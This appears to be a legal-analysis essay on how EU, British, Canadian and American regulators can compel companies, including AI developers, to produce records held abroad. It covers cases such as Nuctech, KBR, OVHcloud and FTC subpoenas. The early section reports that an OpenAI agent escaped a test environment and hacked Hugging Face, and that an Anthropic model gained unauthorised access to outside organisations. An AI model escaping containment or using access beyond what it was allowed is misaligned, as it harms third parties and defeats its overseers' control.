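The AI Office used Article 91 within weeks, sending its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives 1 September instead, but that seems to be when the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing, as TIC's en la Web reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Both put the number of recipients at more than 30.

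The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the new rules for AI systems, a company can decline to answer a simple request. Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from other requests. It obliges the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. A company that refused might still argue that the title had misled it, but the Commission could avoid that argument by using a different title.

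In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the first requests had gone to providers around the world. Some requests concerned security and the risks of the most advanced models, while others concerned copyright and transparency. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

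During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies over the incidents. They had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. If the answers are also insufficient, the AI Office will have met the condition for testing the models under Article 92.

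The dispute so far is about what the Act covers, not where the records are. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers told reporters that the AI Office therefore has no power over the incidents. This exemption could protect a developer better than a data embassy, because it would cover some test records wherever they were. But it offers less protection once the model is on sale, because the Act then requires the company to explain how it tested the model.

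The AI Office also has few people to read the answers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the evaluation unit in July, or roughly one for each company that received a request. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the office has since sought experts' advice on "embedded evaluations" of the most capable models, which suggests it is preparing to test some of them.

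On 5 December, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open its first formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission had not yet fined any provider under Article 101, and none of these reports mentions a decision demanding access to a model.

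## Nuctech and the EU's demand for mailboxes on servers in China

The closest EU precedent for a dispute over a data zone is the case of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In April 2024 the European Commission inspected Nuctech's Polish and Dutch offices and demanded staff mailboxes that were on servers in China. Nuctech asked the EU courts to suspend the demand and lost twice, but both rulings were provisional. When Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) reviewed the case in June, the General Court, which hears challenges to Commission decisions first, had not yet decided whether the demand was lawful.

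The two defences in the Nuctech case are that the data are abroad and that the law there forbids disclosure. A company in a data zone would also use them. Both are simpler than a defence based on inviolability, which nobody had promised for the servers in China.

### The request for 21 mailboxes

The Commission was using the Foreign Subsidies Regulation of 2022, which lets it investigate companies whose support from non-EU governments may distort competition in the EU. Its inspectors were in Nuctech's offices from 23 to 26 April and asked for the contents of several employees' mailboxes. According to the General Court's *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), the two subsidiaries replied that these employees were Chinese citizens and that their email was on the parent company's servers in China.

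The Commission asked the subsidiaries to place a "legal hold" on the mailboxes, so that nobody could delete anything, and to produce the contents by 27 May. The subsidiaries sued two days after that deadline. Their lawyers said in VBB's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026) that there were 21 mailboxes and that the group had archived them in China before there was any suspicion. If so, Nuctech did not move them to escape the investigation, although a company that did would use the same arguments.

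### Inspections inside and outside the Union

The Regulation has separate rules for inspections inside and outside the Union. Under Article 14, which covers those inside, inspectors may enter business premises, question staff, seal rooms and examine records "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored". They may also demand any information the company can access. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies*, a company that obstructs an inspection can face a fine of up to 1% of annual turnover, and daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until it complies. The Commission can also decide the case on the "facts available", which may leave the company worse off than if it had cooperated.

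Under Article 15, the Commission may inspect premises outside the Union only if it has notified the government of the country concerned and that government does not object. In a data embassy, the host state's silence would probably not be enough, because a treaty like Estonia's also requires the guest state's approval for entry.

China would almost certainly have objected to an inspection on its territory under Article 15. The Commission stayed within Article 14 and told the people it could reach, in Poland and the Netherlands, to retrieve the email. Nuctech complained, in effect, that this made Article 15 pointless. The complaint has some merit, because if a Polish subsidiary must retrieve whatever is on a Chinese server, China's right to object prevents little more than a physical search. But most legal systems distinguish between ordering a person to produce something and searching a place,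 and American prosecutors relied on the same distinction against Microsoft.

### How the General Court's president answered Nuctech

The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-284/24* (2024) lists the five arguments the subsidiaries made in their main action. In their request for a suspension, they developed only two: that the Commission had no power to demand documents held in China, and that Chinese law prohibited disclosure. To get a suspension, they needed an arguable case, an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm, and interests that outweighed the Commission's. Marc van der Woude, the General Court's president, ruled against them on all three points on 12 August 2024.

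**The data are outside the Union.** Van der Woude relied on earlier competition rulings about Intel, in which EU judges held that EU law can apply to conduct abroad that has "foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects" in the Union. He inferred that the Commission must also be entitled to request information from companies abroad. Otherwise it could not investigate effectively, and companies would have a reason to store their data outside the EU.

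Van der Woude made that inference rather quickly. The Intel rulings concern whose rules apply to a company's conduct, and it does not follow that officials may collect evidence of that conduct wherever the evidence is held. He reasoned mainly from what an investigator needs and did not ask where the retrieval of an email takes place, as Judge Carney had in the Microsoft case. An investigator's needs are a good reason to give the Commission such a power, but a weaker reason to find that it already has it. The text of Article 14 offers better support because it extends to whatever the inspected company can access.

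Nuctech said that its subsidiaries lacked access to data in China and that its parent company would have to answer any request for it. Van der Woude found that the subsidiaries had never explained why they could not get the email themselves. They also had not denied that staff could open the mailboxes from laptops connected to the Chinese servers.

The subsidiaries argued that China's laws on data security, personal information and state secrets forbade disclosure. Violating the state secrets law carries up to seven years in prison for the individuals responsible. Van der Woude noted that each provision prohibits disclosure only without prior approval from the Chinese authorities. Nuctech had not shown that it had applied for approval and been refused, or that any of the mailboxes contained state secrets, and it had not suggested another way to provide the information. Most of the other penalties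 were fines, for which Nuctech could seek compensation later. He added that the validity of a Commission decision depends on EU law, not Chinese law.

In balancing the interests, Van der Woude gave most weight to Nuctech's own choices. Because the company had decided to do business in the EU, it could not, in principle, use another state's rules to resist EU law. It was free to store its email wherever it liked, but could not use that freedom as a reason to refuse access. He also repeatedly noted that the mailboxes belonged to people doing their daily work in the EU.

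### What the two rulings left undecided

Van der Woude wrote that he was not prejudging the main case. Nuctech failed to show an arguable case, even though that requires only one argument that does not look unfounded. It failed partly because it had argued so little, and he called its submission on Chinese law "extremely laconic". A company with a refusal letter from a ministry and an affidavit from its IT department might do better.

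The vice-president of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected Nuctech's appeal on 21 March 2025 (case C-720/24 P(R)). Nuctech argued that it also risked having its business suspended or its licences revoked in China, but it did not show that the harm would be serious and that damages could not repair it. The vice-president found no urgency and did not examine the other conditions because, as Wolters Kluwer explains, a request must meet every condition to succeed. The Court of Justice has therefore not endorsed Van der Woude's remarks about data held abroad.

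Neither ruling decided whether the EU has a right to demand anything that computers in a European office can technically open. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026) summarises the courts' message as such a right, and that may turn out to be the law.

An enlarged panel of the General Court heard the main case on 14 April 2026. According to VBB, the new questions were whether international law allowed the requests and whether the mailboxes were "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection". An employee in Warsaw with a working password clearly has access, but this is much less clear for an old mailbox that she must ask head office to restore from an archive.

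If "accessible" means only what local staff can open today, a company that keeps records in a data zone can defeat an inspection by cancelling the staff's logins. Lawyers writing on an NYU blog discussed the 2024 ruling in terms of "siloing" data within a corporate group, and noted that there was no evidence that Nuctech's subsidiaries had been cut off. If "accessible" also covers what a subsidiary could obtain by asking its parent, judges will have to decide what happens when the parent refuses.

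It isn't clear whether Nuctech ever produced the mailboxes. Agence Europe's *Unfair foreign subsidies* reported that the Commission had found enough evidence to open an in-depth investigation on 11 December 2025. Nuctech responded by offering to cooperate.

### China's order not to cooperate

On 15 May 2026, a month after the hearing, China's Ministry of Justice declared the Commission's cross-border investigation of Nuctech improper and forbade anyone to carry it out or assist it. This was the first use of a regulation China issued in April, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). The order binds any organisation or individual, so on its face it covers a Polish technician or a Dutch law firm, whereas an earlier Chinese order, under rules from 2021, bound only Chinese parties.

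In August, China issued a second order over the Commission's investigation of the online retailer JD.com, which wanted to buy the German retailer Ceconomy. Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026) quoted a commerce ministry spokesperson complaining that the EU had demanded extensive information from banks in China, some of it unrelated to the case.

In 2024 Nuctech could not show that Chinese authorities had refused permission, but a ministry has now publicly prohibited cooperation. The order probably came too late to affect the pending case, because judges assess a Commission decision on the facts known when the Commission adopted it, in this case April 2024. In a new dispute, the order would make the risk of punishment in China much easier to prove, and a company could cite it to argue for a suspension or a smaller fine.

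I doubt it would do more than that.

### Foreign secrecy law in EU trade cases

Chinese companies had tried similar arguments for years in disputes over import duties. Geopolitechs describes an investigation of coated paper in about 2010, in which Chinese banks withheld loan files, citing confidentiality. The Commission replaced the missing figures with outside benchmarks, including interest rates for lower-rated companies in Taiwan, and concluded that the paper makers had received large subsidies. The paper makers challenged the result in court and lost. The Commission took the same approach to solar panels, hot-rolled steel and glass fibre fabrics, and Geopolitechs reports that the General Court backed that approach again in 2023.

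In these cases, when exporters cited Chinese secrecy law to explain missing files, the Commission treated the omission as non-cooperation and used other evidence. It did not force anyone to break Chinese law, but the exporters had to bear the consequences.

The method suits loans better than AI models. A market interest rate can replace a missing loan file, but no benchmark can show whether a particular model helps people build weapons. The AI Act's articles on models also contain no rule on "facts available". The AI Office could still treat missing technical documentation as an infringement, but it could not base a finding about the model's behaviour on worst-case assumptions.

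### Applying the case to AI models

Simmons & Simmons expects the final Nuctech judgment to influence other EU investigations, including those under AI law. Van der Woude's point about effectiveness applies easily to AI law as well. The AI Office also needs to rely less on the Intel rulings, because the AI Act expressly covers providers outside the Union.

The same burden of proof would probably apply too. A developer that cited Saudi law as a reason to withhold records would have to identify the provision, show that it covered those records, apply for any permission available and suggest another way to supply the information, such as a redacted copy. In Bahrain, the developer would struggle to identify a provision, because the cloud decree contains no penalty for disclosing content.

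The case could directly help inspectors of AI systems, because the new Article 75a of the AI Act uses the same phrase about the medium on which data are stored as the Foreign Subsidies Regulation. If the General Court decides that inspectors in Warsaw were entitled to demand email from a server in China, an inspector in a developer's Dublin office would have a good argument for making an employee open a file stored in Riyadh.

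The AI Office has no power to inspect AI models, but it can write to the provider, an advantage the Commission lacked in Nuctech's offices. Nuctech's subsidiaries could say that the mailboxes were a matter for their parent company, but a developer that ran its own safety tests can hardly say that the results belong to someone else.

Some of Van der Woude's reasoning fits AI records badly. He relied on the fact that the mailboxes served people working in the EU, but engineers who test a model in California and store the results in Riyadh do no work in the EU. The link to Europe is the sale of the model there. That should be enough under the AI Act, but the AI Office would have to show this from the Act itself, since the Nuctech rulings would be of little help.

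A provider with no EU subsidiary presents a more practical problem, because regulators have no EU office to inspect and no laptop to open. The provider has still chosen to sell in the EU and accepted its rules, as Nuctech did. But if it has no assets there, regulators would have to rely mainly on the threat of losing European customers to make it comply.

Van der Woude accepted that a Commission demand could be challenged if it infringed public international law. Servers in a zone protected by treaty would raise that issue, though Nuctech's ordinary company servers did not. A guest state could bring such a challenge to defend its own archives, much as Timor-Leste defended its papers against Australia. A private developer in a Saudi hub would have a weak claim to the same protection.

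## Canadian and British orders for records that foreign companies hold abroad

The EU courts gave Nuctech only provisional answers. British judges have examined more closely whether a power to demand documents covers a foreign company, and they reached opposite conclusions under two statutes. In Ontario, a judge ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud to hand over customer records, although French officials had said French law applied. The company now faces criminal charges in Canada for failing to comply.

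### KBR and the Serious Fraud Office

In 2017 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates major fraud and bribery in Britain, suspected a British company, Kellogg Brown & Root Ltd, of bribery. On 25 July the SFO sent its American parent, KBR Inc, a notice seeking documents that KBR Inc held outside the United Kingdom, according to Peters & Peters' *Supreme Court blow for SFO on extraterritorial effect of section 2 notices* (2021). KBR Inc had British subsidiaries but no fixed place of business of its own in the United Kingdom.

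The notice rested on section 2(3) of the Criminal Justice Act 1987, which lets the SFO require people to produce documents. Refusing is a crime, as the UK Supreme Court's *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021) explains. The High Court upheld the notice, reasoning that the section covered foreign companies with a "sufficient connection" to Britain. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling on 5 February 2021, according to Dechert's *Stop in the name of the Law* (2021).

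Like the American judges in the Microsoft case, the justices started from a presumption that statutes apply only within the country that enacts them. Parliament often overrides this presumption explicitly, as in a 1988 statute that makes torture a crime in the United Kingdom "or elsewhere". Section 2(3) had no such words, so the SFO had to persuade the court that Parliament had implied them.

It failed largely because of the treaty system. Parliament had passed a series of laws on mutual legal assistance, with rules on how investigators use and return the evidence. The justices thought it "inherently improbable" that Parliament had meant to leave in place "a parallel system" that ran on "the unilateral demand of the SFO". The Court of Appeal quotes the passage at length in *CMA v Volkswagen AG & BMW AG* (2024) because the carmakers relied on it.

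KBR protects a company because it is foreign, regardless of where it stores its records. The presumption applies weakly to Britain's own nationals, "if it applies at all", so a London company could probably not cite the case to withhold files it kept in Riyadh. The justices also did not overturn an earlier decision that the tax authority could demand information from a British taxpayer living abroad. The authority could use this power only to check what the taxpayer owed, and ignoring the demand was not a crime. An AI regulator that asks a developer about its own model is in much the same position as the tax authority.

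British police still have an alternative to treaty requests after KBR. The Crime (Overseas Production Orders) Act, which Osler's *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* compares with the American CLOUD Act, covers electronic data held abroad. But it is for criminal investigations, so it would not help an AI regulator.

### Why BMW and Volkswagen lost

In March 2022, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating a suspected cartel over the recycling of old cars. It sent notices to the British subsidiaries of BMW and Volkswagen. Each notice also covered the German parent and "any other legal entities" in the same business.

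BMW's British subsidiary answered for itself but said it could not "access or call for" documents held by its parent. BMW AG, the parent, replied that the CMA had no power over it and that volunteering the documents might breach German and EU data protection law. In December 2022 the CMA imposed the maximum penalty on BMW AG of £30,000 plus £15,000 a day until it complied. Volkswagen's parent asked the High Court to set its notice aside.

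Both carmakers won at first, in a joint ruling of the High Court and the Competition Appeal Tribunal in February 2023 that called the CMA's position "aggressively extraterritorial". Even this ruling required a British subsidiary to produce documents held abroad if it controlled them. According to the law firm Travers Smith, the carmakers had not disputed that the subsidiaries must produce whatever they controlled. The dispute was about which companies had to respond, and the location of the files hardly mattered.

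The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 17 January 2024. The case depended on the meaning of two expressions in the Competition Act 1998. Section 26 lets the CMA demand documents from "any person", and the Act defines a person to include an "undertaking". In competition law, an undertaking is a whole business, however many companies it consists of.

The judges interpreted "any person" in light of the power's purpose. The Act's ban on cartels covers an agreement made in Japan, for example, by companies with no British presence, if they intend to carry it out in Britain. The CMA's power to open investigations extends just as far. Because section 26 serves those investigations, the judges expected clear words if Parliament had meant it to apply only within Britain, and they found none. A narrower reading would leave "a gaping lacuna" in the CMA's powers and give conspirators "a perverse incentive"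 to organise offshore, which the judges thought would be easy in the digital era.

That last argument would have applied equally to KBR, since bribery crosses borders as easily as price-fixing does, yet the SFO lost. The better distinction is that the CMA had no treaty system to bypass. Britain had signed a memorandum with competition authorities in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in 2020. It included a model agreement on investigative help, but nobody had concluded an agreement based on it. The penalty was also civil by then, whereas KBR Inc had faced a criminal one.

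An AI Act request looks more like the CMA's notice, because refusing it leads to a fine and no treaty system exists for obtaining AI safety paperwork.

The judges' reading of "undertaking" also means that when the CMA serves a notice on one company, the law treats that company as having access to everything the business holds. The company cannot argue that it has no legal power to make its parent or a sister company produce the documents. So a developer that gave its test files to a separate Gulf subsidiary, and locked the rest of the group out of them, would gain no protection in a British competition case. The AI Office cannot simply apply the same rule, because Article 91 of the AI Act places the duty on the "provider" and does not mention undertakings.

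An order to a foreign company can be lawful but hard to enforce. The CMA's barrister conceded that a dawn raid on premises abroad was "out of the question" and that penalties against a foreign company could be hard to enforce. The judges replied that these practical difficulties did not limit what Parliament had authorised. They also cited the European Commission's evidence to an OECD forum in 2018. The Commission said that in competition cases it had so far refrained from enforcing procedural fines on companies outside the European Economic Area, and that it often wrote to a subsidiary in the EU instead. Unless the Commission's practice has changed since 2018, fining a Californian AI developer merely for refusing to hand over documents would be a new step for it.

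Volkswagen and BMW appealed again, and the UK Supreme Court's case page for *R (on the application of Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft) v Competition and Markets Authority* gives 14 February 2024 as the date of issue. The issues are whether section 26 applies abroad and whether a company must produce documents that it has no legal means of getting from another company. The page lists no hearing or judgment.

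### "Virtual presence" in Canada

Canada's Criminal Code lets a judge order a person to produce documents in that person's possession or control. The provision does not mention companies abroad, and Canadian judges have interpreted that omission in the opposite way to the court in KBR.

In the leading case, *Brecknell* (2018), police in British Columbia wanted data from Craigslist, a Californian advertising site. Two lower courts refused to order a company outside Canada to produce it, but the province's Court of Appeal held that Craigslist's "virtual presence" in the province was enough, because it served users there. Alberta's Court of Appeal applied the same reasoning to Facebook in *Love* (2022), and Canada's Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, as the Federal Court noted in a later decision. A Quebec judge also ordered the company behind Snapchat to produce information stored in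 California, according to McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police*.

These precedents are weaker than they look. The judges heard mostly from prosecutors, and no company appeared before them to oppose an order. A Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands points out in privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025) that Craigslist had promised to comply if the police got an order, and that Facebook had already handed over its data. He adds that the Code's only territorial provision gives production orders effect "throughout Canada", which if anything suggests that they don't apply outside the country.

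The Canadian government has proposed an explicit rule in Bill C-22, which would let courts authorise police to request subscriber details and transmission data directly from foreign platforms, according to the law professor Michael Geist. The bill would also let the justice minister authorise arrangements for enforcing similar foreign decisions against people in Canada. A defence lawyer could call the bill an admission that current law does not reach that far, but governments often legislate only to settle a disputed point of law.

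### The order against OVHcloud

OVHcloud is the first company in these cases to refuse an order and have its own government's support. It sells cloud services in more than 140 countries and promises customers that their data will be subject to the law of the place where it is stored.

On 19 April 2024, during a national security investigation, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police obtained a production order against the French parent and its Canadian subsidiary. The police wanted the account details and metadata linked to four internet addresses, but not the contents of any messages. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia, according to Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty*.

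Court documents seen by heise online indicate that the subsidiary runs data centres in Canada and had no technical access to the parent's European data (*Canadian Court*). The parent said that it did not operate in Canada and that French law forbade it to answer. It offered to preserve the data while the police requested them under the mutual assistance treaty between Canada and France. France promised to speed up such a request, which OVHcloud (2026) said would probably take weeks.

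### What the French statute forbids

The French blocking statute is Law 68-678 of 26 July 1968. The government described how it works on 3 March 2026, in a written answer to the member of parliament Bastien Lachaud, published in the Assemblée nationale's *Décision d'un tribunal canadien concernant OVHcloud*. The law has two separate prohibitions:

- Article 1 forbids giving any foreign public authority information that touches on France's security, sovereignty, public order or essential economic interests.
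- Article 1 bis covers information sought as evidence for foreign court or administrative proceedings. Its aim is to make such requests go through the treaties on international cooperation.

Unlike Article 1, which protects secrets, Article 1 bis is a rule about how information is requested. It can apply even to ordinary information, such as the name on a hosting account, which France may be willing to hand over if the request follows the proper procedure. An individual who violates either article faces up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, and a company faces a fine of €90,000.

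A company that receives a foreign demand can take it to SISSE, the economic security service of the French economy ministry. Since a decree of February 2022, SISSE has issued formal opinions on whether the law applies to a demand, and the company is meant to pass the opinion on to the foreign authority. SISSE can also ask a liaison magistrate to explain the law to that authority, or use diplomatic channels. The French government said the law applies to foreign demands for data on servers in France, and that it opposes any attempt to bypass the treaties.

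### How the Ontario judge weighed the French law

Justice Heather Perkins-McVey of the Ontario Court of Justice upheld the order against both companies on 25 September 2025. Privacylawyer.ca's account goes through her reasoning issue by issue, and its author thinks she was wrong on nearly all of it.

She found that the Canadian subsidiary had enough possession or control of the records, partly because it had helped police in an earlier case by supplying details for an address hosted in Germany. The critic answers that a subsidiary does not control its parent, and that passing on a request shows only that the parent agreed to help. He is right that the finding punishes cooperation, and a sensible subsidiary will now tell the police to write to head office.

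The parent had a virtual presence in Canada because OVHcloud had data centres there and its website presented the group as one global business. This goes a little further than *Brecknell* because part of the evidence was marketing copy, but a company that markets itself worldwide as a single cloud should not be surprised when a judge accepts that description.

The Criminal Code lets a judge revoke or vary an order if the law protects the information from disclosure. Perkins-McVey accepted the French authorities' statement that the 1968 law applied, but she gave that law little weight because France had rarely enforced it, she saw no "real risk" of a prosecution, and courts elsewhere had treated it as an "empty vessel". She also held that the police did not have to use the treaty and that the national security interest outweighed comity.

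The critic objects that a law binds people whether or not anyone enforces it, and that Canadians would be furious if a court in Paris said the same about a Canadian statute. This is a good argument about respect between states but a less convincing one about hardship. A judge deciding how hard an order will be on a company needs to know whether the company will face consequences for obeying it, and a record of almost no prosecutions is relevant evidence.

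The treaty is the harder point for the court, because France had offered to provide the same data quickly under it, without breaking any country's law. OVHcloud would probably have won under the Irish test in *Walsh*, which allows an order for records abroad only as a last resort.

The critic understood in December 2025 that the ruling was under appeal. On 31 July 2026 OVHcloud announced that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and obstructing justice. OVHcloud did not mention the appeal in its statement, but charges would make little sense if a higher court had revoked the order. Both companies say they will fight the charges. Canada may struggle to collect a fine in Roubaix, where the parent has its headquarters, but the group has two data centres in Canada.

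### If a guest state passed a ban for its data zone

A guest state could enact a law like France's 1968 statute for its data zone and make it a crime to give anything stored there to a foreign authority. If Bahrain's cabinet had designated France under its cloud decree, a French company could argue that the 1968 statute applied to its files in Manama.

The company would then have two conflicting duties. British, Canadian and EU judges have not treated such a conflict as an automatic excuse. They leave the order standing and then consider the foreign ban as a possible reason to soften the order or the penalty. British competition law, for example, allows a "reasonable excuse" for not complying, but the CMA decided that BMW AG had none, despite its concern about data protection law. American judges weigh the conflict as a matter of comity.

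The Ontario ruling suggests that a company would need more than an official letter confirming that the ban applies. It would also need evidence that prosecutors enforce the ban against people in its position. A law written last year for a new data zone would have no history of enforcement. The guest state could create one only by prosecuting someone, most likely its own customers or their staff. In Nuctech's case, China used another method, a public order that named the investigation and forbade anyone to assist it. Under a test of real risk, that kind of order probably carries more weight than France's offer to help. If so, the test gives states an unfortunate incentive to issue such orders.

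The guest state must also be able to punish the people who can open the files. If the engineers with the passwords live in San Francisco and never travel to the guest state, a judge will doubt that they are in much danger. A fine on the French scale would not deter an AI company, because the ceiling of €90,000 is less than a hundredth of the €15 million that the EU can impose on even a small provider that refuses a request. But an individual engineer would fear six months in prison, so a ban aimed at staff would be more effective than one aimed at the company.

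A guest state that wants foreign judges to respect its ban would do well to copy the other half of the French system too, which is an office that answers requests and a channel that delivers the records. France could point to an existing treaty, but that treaty covers criminal cases, so the guest state would have to build a channel for AI regulators itself, ideally with a deadline. A judge who followed *Walsh* might then require the regulator to try that channel first, but the Ontario court would apparently let the regulator choose whether to use it.

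An AI developer would also start with less sympathy than OVHcloud, because a regulator asks a developer about its own conduct. OVHcloud was not suspected of anything and only held records about someone else.

A company resisting such an order might do better to ask only for redactions. Because of EU data protection law, Ontario's Divisional Court in 2024 let BMW AG black out irrelevant personal data in documents it had to produce for a Canadian lawsuit. Fasken's *International Comity Prevails* (2024), written by BMW's lawyers, presents this as a victory for comity. The case was easy because the other side lost nothing it needed, but AI records often allow the same compromise. A developer could remove users' names from an incident log and still show the regulator how the model failed.

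## American subpoenas and the new duties of AI companies

On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered Anthropic and OpenAI to produce documents about their safety incidents. Storing those documents in a data zone would probably not have let either company withhold them. For more than forty years, American judges have ordered companies to bring their own records back from abroad and have imposed daily fines on those that refused, including companies owned by foreign governments.

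### The FTC's demands

The FTC opened its investigation in the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It presumably wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. If a company advertised a model as safe after its own tests had shown otherwise, the FTC would need both the advertisement and the test report to prove deception.

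On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). An executive under oath can be required to explain what a report contains and where the company keeps it, even if the file is in Riyadh. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*), while Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models.

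Both sets of demands are civil investigative demands, which the FTC issues under section 20 of the Federal Trade Commission Act (15 U.S.C. § 57b-1). The FTC can send one to anyone who may have relevant material in their "possession, custody, or control" to require documents, written answers or testimony. Section 20 does not restrict where the material is held.

Section 6(b) of the same Act also lets the FTC collect information for market studies. The FTC used this power in 2024 to question Anthropic, OpenAI and three larger companies about their partnerships, and has since opened another study into chatbots. Such studies usually end in a report and can take years (Claims Journal, 2025), so they are a poor way to find out about a recent incident.

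### How the FTC enforces a demand

A company that receives a civil investigative demand has up to 20 days to ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow it. If the company still refuses to comply, it does not owe a fine straight away. The FTC must first ask a federal court to enforce the demand, which it can do wherever the company does business. Under the Supreme Court's 1950 Morton Salt decision, the judge checks that the agency has authority to investigate, that the demand is not too vague and that the information is reasonably relevant. Few companies can defeat a demand under this test. If the company then disobeys the judge's order, it is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine it for each day of delay.

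Under the AI Act, by contrast, a company can be punished as soon as it refuses a request from the AI Office, but the Office has no working daily penalty when it asks about models.

American law also deters companies from moving records out of reach. Section 10 of the FTC Act, which Congress wrote in 1914 with ledgers in mind, makes it a crime to "willfully remove out of the jurisdiction of the United States" a company's documentary evidence, punishable by up to three years in prison. A judge might doubt that copying a file to Riyadh removes it if an identical file remains in San Francisco, but sending away the only copy after the FTC's letter arrived would fit the wording well. A separate statute provides up to 20 years in prison for destroying or concealing records to obstruct a federal investigation.

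A foreign company with no American office is harder to reach. In 1980 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a subpoena that the FTC had posted to the glassmaker Saint-Gobain in Paris. The judges held that delivering a compulsory order on French soil was an exercise of American power there, and that Congress had not authorised the FTC to do it by post. Under a law Congress passed the same year, the FTC can serve a civil investigative demand abroad by the methods that courts use for lawsuits, and the federal court in Washington can enforce it if the company has sufficient ties to the United States. A Gulf developer that sold its model to Americans would probably have such ties.

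The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 also lets the FTC use section 20 on behalf of a foreign regulator. The Act covers agencies of foreign governments and of organisations made up of states, which seems to include the European Commission. The foreign agency must be investigating fraud, deception or conduct substantially similar to what the FTC's own laws prohibit. If the AI Office suspected a Californian developer of lying about its safety tests, it could ask the FTC for help, but a complaint about missing technical documentation would probably not qualify. The FTC can refuse a request, and the Act expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

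### What refusal has cost

After the commodities trader Marc Rich lost its appeal in 1983, a fine of $50,000 a day began to run that June. In August, federal agents stopped a Swissair flight in New York and removed two trunks of company papers. The Swiss government then seized the papers in the company's offices in Zug and barred it from handing them over. The fine kept running. By the time the company pleaded guilty in October 1984 it had paid about $21 million:

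$21,000,000 ÷ $50,000 = 420 days.

The Swiss seizure went further than a promise of inviolability would, but the American court did not accept it as an excuse for defying the subpoena. One reason may be that the company had already resisted the subpoena for a year before the seizure.

The Bank of Nova Scotia received two subpoenas for Caribbean records. A judge in Florida fined it $500 a day for resisting the first, a small sum for a large bank. The fine for resisting the second was $25,000 a day for 73 days, or $1,825,000. The bank was only a witness, but an appeals court upheld that sum in 1984 and agreed that the bank had not made a good-faith effort to comply.

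A large AI company could afford fines on this scale. At $50,000 a day, a year of refusal costs $18.25 million, less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. But a judge may consider the company's means and set the fine at whatever level is likely to make it comply. In 2023 a judge in Washington fined Twitter $50,000 for the first day that it failed to comply with a warrant and doubled the amount each day. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000. After 15 days it would have owed about $1.6 billion. Few companies would want to risk a fine that large, although an appeals court might well have stepped in before then.

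### When foreign law forbids disclosure

An American court can order disclosure even if obeying the order would break a foreign blocking statute. The Supreme Court said so in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the leading American case on foreign secrecy laws. People injured in a 1980 plane crash in Iowa had sued two state-owned French manufacturers and asked for documents. The manufacturers replied that the plaintiffs had to use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on obtaining evidence abroad, and that the French blocking statute forbade any other way. The Court held that the treaty was optional.

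Four of the nine justices would have made the treaty the normal first step. The majority preferred to leave the choice to each trial judge, and listed the factors that bear on comity:

- how important the documents are to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- whether refusal would harm important American interests, or disclosure would harm those of the state where the information is.

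Appeals courts have added the hardship that disclosure would cause and the company's good faith.

A developer that tested its model in California and stored the results in Riyadh would do badly on this list. The information originated in the United States, and Saudi Arabia has little interest in it apart from the rent it earns for storing it. The developer's best argument would be about specificity, because a 50-page demand for documents on safeguards in general is easier to challenge than a request for one named report. It would have a stronger case if Saudi engineers had run the tests in Saudi Arabia, particularly if the results described weaknesses in Saudi government systems.

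The federal appeals court that covers California applied these factors to a Chinese state company, Beijing Ever Bright, in 1992. The company had lost an American lawsuit and refused to disclose its assets, citing China's state secrets law and an order from Chinese authorities not to comply. The judges accepted that the company faced real trouble in China if it complied, but upheld a fine of $10,000 a day. They noted that it could avoid disclosure by paying what it owed. A developer that objected to an FTC demand would have no equally simple way to avoid disclosure.

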